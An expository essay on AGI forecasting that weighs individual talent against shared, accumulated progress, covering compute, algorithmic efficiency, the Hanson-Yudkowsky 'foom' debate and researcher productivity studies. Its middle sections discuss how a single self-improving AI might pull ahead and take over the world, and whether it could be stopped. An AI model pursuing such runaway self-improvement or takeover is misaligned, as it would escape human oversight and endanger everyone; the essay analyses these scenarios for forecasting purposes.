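# Individual talent and shared progress in forecasts of artificial general intelligence

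## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a skilled human. A timeline is a forecaster's estimate of when AGI, or some stated milestone on the way to it, will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Many timelines differ because forecasters disagree about what moves AI research forward. Some credit the skill of a few exceptional researchers, while others credit accumulation, the adding up of partial results from many people and projects. A partial result is any finding, method, tool or dataset that solves part of a problem and that others can build on. The growth of computing power complicates the dispute because it can make either explanation look better than it is.

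Timelines also differ because they date different things. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, requires a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults that wording for leaving out physical skills such as locomotion. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses a more exact test. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, the system must beat top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost at most five times as much as a person. The panel's median date is 2050. Lee also notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual survey of the field, forecast AGI for 2027 without defining it.

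In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a narrower milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", to arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team in the world without AI. Such a system might come well before one that can do everyone else's job, so different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. They don't explain all of it, because the same forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Looking at the same evidence, the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in how fast an exponential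 accelerates can move its dates a great deal.

### Three inputs to progress

AI progress draws on computing power (or "compute"), on researchers' work and on existing knowledge. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, fit these together in two stages. Researchers start from the methods they already have and find better ones. The better methods, combined with the compute that a developer spends on training, then yield a more capable model. For the first stage they begin with a formula from the economics of innovation:

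Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of current methods, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of improvement, a loss that forecasters call the parallelisation penalty. The other exponent, β, describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. If β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more work than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence of this from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors, so steady growth has needed an ever larger research effort.

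Both stages use compute, since researchers also need it to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs; the rest went into experiments and other training that never directly reached a public product. The boundary between compute and labour has also blurred, because an AI system that writes code for a research team does a researcher's work but uses compute to do it.

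Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. Suppose a laboratory used 100 units of computation to train last year's model, and a new method would reach the same performance with 50. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the laboratory adopts the new method this year and uses 300 units, its effective compute is 300 × 2 = 600 units at last year's efficiency. This is a sixfold increase, with a factor of 3 from more chips and a factor of 2 from better methods.

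OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, surpassed a three-year-old design at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. Forecasters also use effective compute to predict dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much of it an AI would need to replace a company's human programmers, then use a model to project when developers will have that much. But the figure of 600 units is the same whether one gifted person found the new method or eighty people each found a piece of it.

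### Four questions inside one

"Does talent or accumulation drive progress?" bundles together four questions:

- How unequal are researchers in skill?
- How soon would someone else have made the discovery?
- Does progress come in few large steps or many small ones?
- How easily do results pass between projects?

Skill here includes speed, technical ability and research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Many quantitative studies leave out differences in skill between researchers. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) acknowledge that productivity can vary greatly between people, but use a simple headcount. They defend this by noting that pay in the relevant occupations has kept a constant premium over general wages since 1970. That offers some reassurance about the average researcher,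 but not about the gap between the average and the best, which is what matters to those who emphasize individual talent.

A discoverer's replaceability is how soon someone else would have made the same discovery without them. It depends on who else was looking and what they already knew, so it can't be inferred from the discoverer's ability alone. One sign of high replaceability is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery at about the same time.

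The size of each step is a separate question. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 documented improvements made training about 33 times faster. The average gain was a little over 4% per improvement, although a few may have been much larger. Improvements also accumulate unusually easily in this contest because the task never changes and each entrant can start from the latest record.

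Spillovers, the benefits one project gets from another's results, may be much smaller among commercial laboratories, which work under different conditions. The nonprofit METR, which measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how fast research was moving at the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that disclosure risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. A company would have less reason to redact if it did not believe in spillovers. Laboratories do share some results. OpenAI published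 a record of how well its successive models predict text, and Anthropic responded with its own, though Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarks that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Rivals can learn from such a record how far ahead a competitor is, but not how it got there.

A researcher can be far more productive than their peers and still bring a discovery forward only slightly. In an invented example, a newly published result puts a discovery within reach, and 91 people start looking for it. Ninety of them are equally able. Each has a 1 in 450 chance of finding it in any given week, so any one of them working alone would need 450 weeks on average, or almost nine years. The last, Nora, is ten times as productive and would need 45 weeks alone. Nora finds it first. Without her, the other ninety would have had a combined chance of roughly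 1 in 5 each week, so they would have needed about five more weeks on average.

If Nora's employer had kept the enabling result private, only three colleagues of ordinary ability would have been in the race with her, and they would have needed about 150 weeks more. Her contribution would then have been nearly three years instead of five weeks, even though her skill was the same. An ordinary researcher who won the same small race would have brought the discovery forward by just as much.

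In either version, the discovery might save 2% of training compute or 90% of it, and what happens next is also open. In the crowded race, Nora's employer gains little by keeping her result secret, since someone outside will have it in five weeks.

The example assumes that the ninety searchers work independently, which is doubtful. People who learned the field from the same papers may all dismiss the same idea, and then adding searchers hardly shortens the wait. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that deep learning has "a long history of simple insights being missed for years". If he is right, some discoveries didn't require rare brilliance but would still have been hard to replace if their discoverers had missed them.

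### Why a forecaster cares

The answers affect how wide a forecast should be as well as where it should be centered. Suppose a milestone is five years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that has the same chance of being made each month, the range covering 90% of cases runs from about three months to fifteen years. If it instead requires a hundred small steps in sequence, each averaging 18 days, the expected wait is still about five years, but fast and slow steps mostly cancel out, and the 90% range narrows to roughly four to six years.

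If progress towards artificial general intelligence depends mostly on a few people, a forecaster needs to know who they are, where they work and whether they have the colleagues and computers they need. Even then, the range of plausible dates stays wide, because one resignation could shift the date. If progress depends mostly on the accumulated work of many researchers, individual careers have little effect on the date, and extending the trend is a reasonable method. Replaceability makes the second case more likely even when skill is very unequal, because many others can do nearly the same work as a leading researcher who leaves.

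The cancelling works only while the steps are independent. Anything that speeds up all of them at once, such as a surge of money or AI systems that help with research, changes the whole trend. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited his March 2025 projections of what a continued trend would bring by the end of 2026 and found them too slow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that extrapolated benchmark trends are too fast, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter pieces of real research work than those trends imply. Both can be right, since benchmark results can improve faster than their old trend while performance on real work lags behind them.

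### How computing power imitates both patterns

Rapid growth in compute can hide a large individual contribution. Suppose compute triples every year for a decade while nobody improves the methods. Effective compute still rises in a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and an observer could easily mistake this for the gradual accumulation of ideas. Now suppose one person makes a discovery in the fourth year with a compute-equivalent gain of 3. The discovery brings one year's growth forward, which is a small kink in a ten-year rise of nearly 60,000-fold.

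The trend in methods may itself depend on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the length of task that AI can complete. In its main version, progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth in task length. When the model also counts human researchers as an input, a rough calculation shows that the same slowdown still reduces growth in task length by about 45%. These results follow from the model's assumptions and don't prove that better algorithms come from more compute, but they show how hardware could account for most of the steadiness in algorithmic progress.

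Compute can just as easily be mistaken for talent. Suppose two researchers are equally able, but one has ten times as much compute and runs 500 experiments while the other runs 50. If one experiment in fifty yields something useful, the first researcher makes ten discoveries and the second makes one. Anyone who ranked them by results would think the first was far more talented. Similarly, if a laboratory opens a new data centre in the same quarter that a famous hire arrives, the hire may get credit for progress that came from the extra compute.

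The opposite confusion also occurs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the number of informative experiments a company can run as E = x × (research compute ÷ compute for one frontier training run), where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. A company with enough research compute for five frontier runs gets 500 useful experiments if it can trust trials at a hundredth of full size, and 5,000 if it can trust trials at a thousandth. A researcher whose judgement makes the smaller trials trustworthy therefore gives the company ten times as many useful experiments with the same compute.

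Historical data often cannot separate these explanations, because staff and computing hardware have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, while the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. A sudden break in a trend may not separate the explanations either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and only in smaller part to automation, without separating the contribution of ideas from that of hardware.

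METR could say more about Anthropic, where it had access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Hardware still played a part, because the AI that sped up the research also ran on chips.

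## One team with the key insight, or many projects sharing results

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long exchange of blog posts about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of all the others. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and some later essays. "Foom" means a fast, local rise in capability, in which a single AI goes from unremarkable to far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours. Both men expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, but Hanson objected mainly to the idea that the rise would be confined to a single AI.

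Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to keep its main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public a computer mouse for the first time, along with video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because effective tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

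Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree on what lets the best competitor in an industry pull ahead. According to Hanson, a lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, and when past wins make the next win easier. It shrinks when information leaks or competitors share standards, because others can then copy the leader. Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's factors and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next round of work. He thought Engelbart's project had too little of it.

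### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky held that a few deep insights into the design of minds account for most of their power. He used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. At Jane Street he guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights to build AI, definitely more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He got the number by comparing what an encyclopedia of cognitive science explained with what it didn't, and admitted that this was closer to intuition than measurement.

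Yudkowsky's better evidence came from evolution. According to him, the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and it has almost exactly the same areas as a chimpanzee's. Five million years was too short for evolution to add much complex machinery, yet only humans do science. He inferred that modest changes in design can produce enormous changes in ability, and that evolution had no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence.

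An AI could also work on its own design. Suppose it stores its memories using some algorithm, and a programmer asks it to invent a better one. If it succeeds, it can adopt the new algorithm and tackle the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A hypothetical $100 bond at 10% earns $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest, and about $1,645 if the owner reinvests it. He wrote an ordinary process as y = f(t), where output depends on time, and a recursive one as dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of growth depends on the output so far. He used the second equation to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue, but he didn't believe that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such an equation.

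He also expected a threshold, like the one in a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction grows or dies out depending on k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron releases. After 10,000 rounds, a k of 1.0006 multiplies the reaction about 400-fold, while a k of 0.9994 shrinks it by about the same factor. Similarly, an AI would take off if each of its improvements led to slightly more than one further improvement, and would stall without outside help if each led to slightly less than one.

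Yudkowsky's argument that the gains would stay in one place rests on the difficulty of trade between AIs. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same code. AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange knowledge or improvements to their source code. He pointed out that AI programs in 2008 took almost no ready-made knowledge from one another, because it was easier for each to relearn it from raw data. He thought biological humans would be excluded from this trade entirely, since nobody can rewrite their brains.

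Yudkowsky later acknowledged that a foom might take two years instead of a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson gave his main answer to the point about trade in "Shared AI Wins", a post of 6 December 2008. He wrote that new technologies first appear in a wide variety of styles and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail were among the styles that lost. Once standards settle, competitors can adopt one another's improvements, and anyone who sticks with an odd design falls behind. On this view, the incompatible designs that Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences were only a sign that the field was young and that its researchers cared more about papers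 than about working products.

Hanson also distinguished a system's content, meaning its small, modular features, from its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features. He thought that AIs would improve mostly by accumulating content, at a rate that depended on how much they already had. Developers who shared content would then improve together, while a project that started from scratch would have to rebuild what the others could borrow. That makes it hard to imagine one project pulling far ahead of the rest.

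Yudkowsky asked in reply whether a human baby doesn't learn from raw data with the right architecture. Hanson answered that babies inherit a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct their attention and tell them things. He used "content" to mean anything inside the architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well, rather than facts such as the capital of France. Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture, except that his AI would start with less built in, so by this point they were disagreeing about how much.

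At Jane Street, Yudkowsky added that an AI with the right design could absorb human knowledge from the internet very quickly, so having a large stock of content would not protect anyone. Hanson replied that plenty of other people would also have machines in their basements, so the winner would need an advantage the others lacked.

### How many insights would it take?

Hanson also calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. A few days later he gave part of his reason: with roughly ten billion people in the world, an AI would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person to take over. That is about 33 doublings, and the AI would start far below the level of one person.

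Yudkowsky expected programmers to spend years bringing the AI to its critical point. From there, the AI would need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to reach advanced nanotechnology, which would make further gains possible. He also thought removing the visible waste in human thinking could by itself speed up the mental part of science a thousandfold. Hanson objected that a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without any idea how to make a car.

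The sum of 33 doublings assumes that capability adds up across people, which is doubtful, since no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a physics department. But Hanson attributed the gap between chimpanzees and humans to culture. He thought our ancestors gained the ability to pass it on, and that everything since has come from what they passed on. He expected the rest of us to outcompete a group of better-designed humans placed in a forest without that inheritance. He granted that one change in design had mattered enormously, and asked how many more like it were left to find.

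### Building AGI and improving it are separate claims

By 2011 Yudkowsky suspected Hanson of switching between two objections, that no large gap in capability exists and that many projects would cross such a gap together. Hanson gave up much of the first objection. When asked about an object brought back from a thousand years in the future, he agreed that its owner could use it to take over the world, probably even if it were the size of a phone. But he denied that one small group could produce such an object alone.

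How AGI is first built is a separate question from how fast it improves afterwards. A small team could find the decisive insight but then be able to improve its system only as fast as it could buy chips. A company with thousands of employees could build AGI from everyone's published results, and that system could then improve itself in private and pull far ahead of all others.

Yudkowsky didn't always tie his prediction about self-improvement to a small team having the key insight. In the case he called the major nightmare, programmers with only partial insight into intelligence build a mind duller than their own but much faster, and it crosses the threshold for self-improvement. Even his "brain in a box in a basement" team combines its own insights with published ones. Proof that AGI came from many people's shared work would therefore count against his picture of a small team, but it would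 barely weaken his prediction about self-improvement.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated that prediction separately, as a set of open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind improves by putting its gains back into its own thinking. Hanson objects that a theorist can get infinite growth on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of factors feed one another, and the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate. His objection to the prediction does not depend on team size.

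A reader's comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* suggests a middle position. The commenter expects software alone to yield a ten- to thousandfold improvement before slow, expensive hardware changes become necessary, with about a hundredfold coming over six to twelve months. Some foom stories have a ten-thousandfold improvement in the first few days. On the commenter's estimate, staying ahead would soon depend on access to hardware, regardless of who had the original idea.

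### Later arguments for the small team

John Carmack, the programmer who co-founded the game company id Software, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2022, according to Transcript.lol, that one person could conceivably write the code for AGI, which would likely run to tens of thousands of lines rather than millions. He thought this might give a single person more leverage than at any other time in history. Thurrott's *John Carmack interview about AGI* quotes a report that Carmack's start-up, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million to pursue AGI.

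A short program can still be very hard to find, so its length doesn't show how many people the search will need. Nor does it show how much the program must learn. The code that defines and trains a language model can be short, but the trained model contains billions of numbers that took a great deal of text and computation to set. Carmack could therefore be right that the code will be short even if Hanson is right that the system will need a lot of content.

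In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) revived the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. He expects a new and far more compute-efficient kind of AI to appear suddenly, in one place, in a world that isn't ready for it. He bases this on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and cites the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he argues, researchers may need only 0–30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, which he describes as figuring things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

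The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30,000, and much of the older debate depends on that difference. Thirty people could do thirty person-years of work in a year, before rivals had much time to learn from them. If the remaining work takes millions of person-years, no small team can finish it alone, and results have plenty of time to spread. But Byrnes counts only the work after the first impressive results. The search for those results could take decades, and a large laboratory might be the one to find them.

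Byrnes acknowledges in *Foom & Doom 1* that most AI safety researchers regard such scenarios as extraordinarily unlikely or "already falsified". One reader who replied gave a roughly 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group had built powerful AI. Another commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years, even if language models stall, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. This is a fair objection to using the brain as evidence, since the brain shows that an efficient design is possible, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it.

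### Later arguments for the many

Hanson returned to the subject in 2010 by comparing minds to cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised themselves there, yet nobody expects a theorist to discover the deep mathematics of cities and build one in the desert that empties all the others. Cities work well because people got many details right. Hanson thinks minds likewise have so many interdependent parts that they improve best by gradual change. After the Jane Street debate he added that AI tends to succeed when hardware becomes cheap enough for researchers to apply old methods more vigorously. On this view, computing power explains much of the progress that an admirer of brilliant individuals might attribute to ideas.

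In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep breakthroughs will come from diverse teams of AI agents rather than from one superintelligent agent. Diverse teams search more of the possible solutions, and some members can take risks while others check the evidence. They are also slower to settle on a wrong answer. For example, most doctors blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers for decades, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept looking and eventually proved that a bacterium was responsible.

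Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page's mathematical result that, under certain conditions, a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. If the result applies to machines, it weakens the idea that a single mind would do everything best. It doesn't show that many companies will reach AGI together, because one company could own the entire team of agents and keep its findings private. That team would be a single project in Hanson's sense, even though Singer and Garzino Demo's sense of "many" would include it.

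### How the 2008 predictions have fared

About fifteen years after the debate, one reader of the collected text scored the predictions that events had since tested by asking which man's followers would have been more surprised. The reader put Hanson slightly ahead overall, but Yudkowsky clearly ahead on two points. Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and he had expected AI to arrive before computer copies of scanned human brains. A second reader scored the debate differently, giving Yudkowsky an obvious advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson an obvious advantage on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

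Yudkowsky's claim to have been right about short timelines is weak, because neither man gave a narrow range of dates, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew even the decade. He has a stronger claim on generality. He argued in 2008 that an AI able to replace a human in biology research could also learn many other jobs, and today's language models are broad in this way. He has since said that he also argued for simple architectures, but the first reader searched the text and couldn't find a clear prediction of this.

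Hanson's strongest point is about computing power. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind of human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Progress since 2012 has come with enormous growth in the computation used for training. Yudkowsky later argued that researchers need so much hardware because they don't understand intelligence well enough. That may be true, and one of his defenders argued that people in 2008 could have gone a long way with today's papers and the machines they already had. But this explanation is consistent with any amount of computing power, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

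The first reader also favoured Hanson on sharing. Most of the field has converged on the Transformer, so a better Transformer helps with speech, images and text. Other readers objected that sharing a method is much easier than sharing what a model has learned. Engineers can train one model on another's output, or average two models that began their training together, but developers still build most large models from scratch. Yudkowsky's apple example has held up better than his forecast about methods.

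The evidence on how much AI depends on human content is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. Language models, which are far less narrow, learn from a significant share of everything people have written. That fits Hanson's view, though Yudkowsky had also imagined an AI that absorbed human knowledge from the internet.

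Readers also disagreed about whether a few insights or many small ones had driven progress. One cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. Another expected someone to match GPT-4 soon with very simple code and at most two new insights. Both were describing GPT-4, so the count depends heavily on what each person calls an insight.

The central prediction, that one AI will improve itself far beyond everything else in a short time, has not been tested. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic shows that some feedback exists. But the speedup was 1.9-fold, at a company full of human researchers, which is very different from an AI improving itself unaided, and it isn't enough to determine whether k is above or below 1. Hanson's alternative, in which many firms and their AIs grow rich together by trading improvements,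 is equally untested.

Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff partly because AI projects had incompatible designs. They no longer do, so that reason has mostly failed, but secrecy could replace it. At Jane Street he suggested that AI developers might behave like financial firms, which don't show competitors their key insights. Hanson's forecast assumes that improvements reach other projects before the leader has built many more on top of them. A laboratory that automated its research and published nothing would test that assumption. Byrnes's estimate can't be checked until someone finds the new kind of AI he expects, and it will become irrelevant if language models reach AGI first.

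## How unequal researchers are

How much a small team can achieve depends partly on how much more productive some researchers are than others. Three people could finish Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in a year if each was ten times as productive as an ordinary researcher. Nobody can measure research skill directly, so most studies infer it from counts of papers or citations.

### How many papers people write

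Alfred Lotka published one of the first counts of papers per author in 1926. He used 6,891 authors from an index of chemistry papers for 1907–1916, according to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*. He found that the number of authors with N papers was roughly proportional to 1/N², a pattern now known as Lotka's law. If 1,000 people write one paper each, the law gives 250 people with two papers, 111 with three and ten with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, there are about 1,635 authors and 5,190 papers in total. The 95 authors with ten or more papers are 6% of all authors and have written 45% of the papers.

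Newer data look even more unequal. Of more than 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011, fewer than 1% published at least one paper every year. This group produced 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. The gaps between top athletes can be far smaller. In the 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics, Usain Bolt finished a tenth of a second, or about 1%, ahead of the man in third place.

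Some of the inequality comes from how scientists assign authorship. A paper with ten authors presumably counts for the top 1% if any one of them is in that group, and heads of large laboratories often put their names on every paper their lab produces. In some fields, a technician can be named on more than a hundred papers without being credited with the ideas.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, became curious about these differences while managing a research group at Bell Labs. He collected publication records from laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reproduced a typical result, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years, while a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers. The distribution was roughly lognormal, meaning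 that the logarithms of people's paper counts form a bell curve.

In 1957 Shockley suggested a reason. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and make the changes that the journal wants. If p₁ is a person's chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, their rate of publication is

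N ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

The logarithm of N is the sum of eight logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Because the eight factors multiply, modest advantages compound. A scientist who is 50% better than average at all eight steps publishes about 26 times as much as average (1.5⁸). Someone who is 50% better at seven steps but only a tenth as good as average at the eighth, perhaps because they rarely finish manuscripts, publishes 1.7 times as much as average.

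Such all-rounders are rare. If half of all scientists are above average at any given step, and the steps are independent, only one in 256 is above average at all eight, and far fewer are 50% better at every one. But a 26-fold advantage doesn't require extraordinary talent at any one step, and several people may be able to achieve it together. Readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post about the 1957 paper, pointed out that collaborators can cover one another's weak steps. One also noted that the second step, making progress, includes getting money for the work. Some of what Shockley counted as ability may therefore be access to resources, which in AI would include computing power.

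The shape of the distribution can't confirm Shockley's account, because other processes produce the same shape. If early success brings money and students, and these bring more success, output will also end up very unequal, even among people who began with the same skills.

### Separating ability from luck

A long list of publications is also a poor guide to important work. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to find out how much of a scientist's influence comes from a lasting personal quality. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They scored each paper by its citations after ten years, then noted where each physicist's most-cited paper fell in the sequence of their papers.

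Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers they published. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career, but Sinatra and colleagues could explain this by how many papers people write at different ages. When they shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the pattern stayed the same.

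One might conclude that physicists are all equally good and that some simply buy more lottery tickets. Sinatra and colleagues built a model on that assumption, with every paper drawing its citations from the same distribution, and it failed. Physicists who had written equally many papers differed widely in how well those papers did, and the biggest hits came from people whose other papers also did well. So they tried a second model:

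citations = Q × p

Here p is the luck of an individual paper, drawn from the same distribution for every scientist, and Q is a fixed number for each scientist. A paper with a p of 15 gets 30 citations if the scientist who wrote it has a Q of 2, and 75 if the scientist has a Q of 5. To estimate Q, Sinatra and colleagues average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, so that one very highly cited paper doesn't dominate the result. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had estimated Qs of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

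Q hardly changes over a career. For 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of each person's work, and in 95.1% of cases the two values differed by no more than chance would produce. Q also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations did, and number of papers was the worst predictor tested. A physicist with a Q of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before one can be expected to reach 30 citations. For a physicist with a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers should reach about 250 citations. Doubling output adds about seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

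Even so, luck matters more than Q for any single paper. On a logarithmic scale the variance of luck is 0.93 and the variance of Q is 0.21, so differences between scientists account for 0.21 ÷ 1.14, or about 18%, of the variation in citations. Over many papers Q matters more, because good and bad luck cancel while Q stays the same. Averaged over 100 papers, the variance of luck falls to about 0.01, and Q accounts for nearly all of the difference between one physicist's typical paper and another's. If a single breakthrough decides when AGI arrives, luck would therefore probably matter a great deal, even if researchers differ widely in ability. Lasting differences in ability matter more if AGI requires a long run of good results from the same people.

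Sinatra and colleagues found the same pattern in six disciplines besides physics, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found it in film, music and books, using the number of ratings or plays in place of citations. But the main sample leaves out everyone who left physics early, so the range of Q could be wider among all who enter a field than among those who stay.

### Fame and position

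Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their model would be mathematically the same if Q reflected something other than ability, such as a scientist's education, institution or gender. Q could also reflect reputation. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, in which a famous scientist tends to get more credit than an unknown one for equally good work. A researcher whose reputation doubles the citations to every paper would have a Q twice as high with no increase in skill.

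Success also attracts money. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt that compared applicants who narrowly won a research grant with applicants who narrowly lost. The two groups should have been about equally good, yet the winners went on to receive more than twice as much further funding. Unlike excess credit, the extra money presumably pays for real discoveries, but the losers could have made discoveries with it too. Someone who takes the winners' longer record as proof of greater skill will underestimate how easily others could have taken their place.

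Citations might concentrate on a few scientists even if nobody judged the work. Researchers traced misprints that spread from one paper's references to another's, and estimated that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. Such copying means that papers with many citations keep gaining more. The simplest model of random copying doesn't fit the physicists' records, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an improved version could produce the pattern that Sinatra and colleagues attribute to Q.

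Sinatra and colleagues found that the papers a physicist published after their greatest success did no better, on average, than the ones before it. This counts against a large effect of fame, because if a famous name drew many citations by itself, the later papers should have done better. It doesn't rule out advantages that a scientist has from the start, such as a place at a well-known university, which would help earlier and later papers equally.

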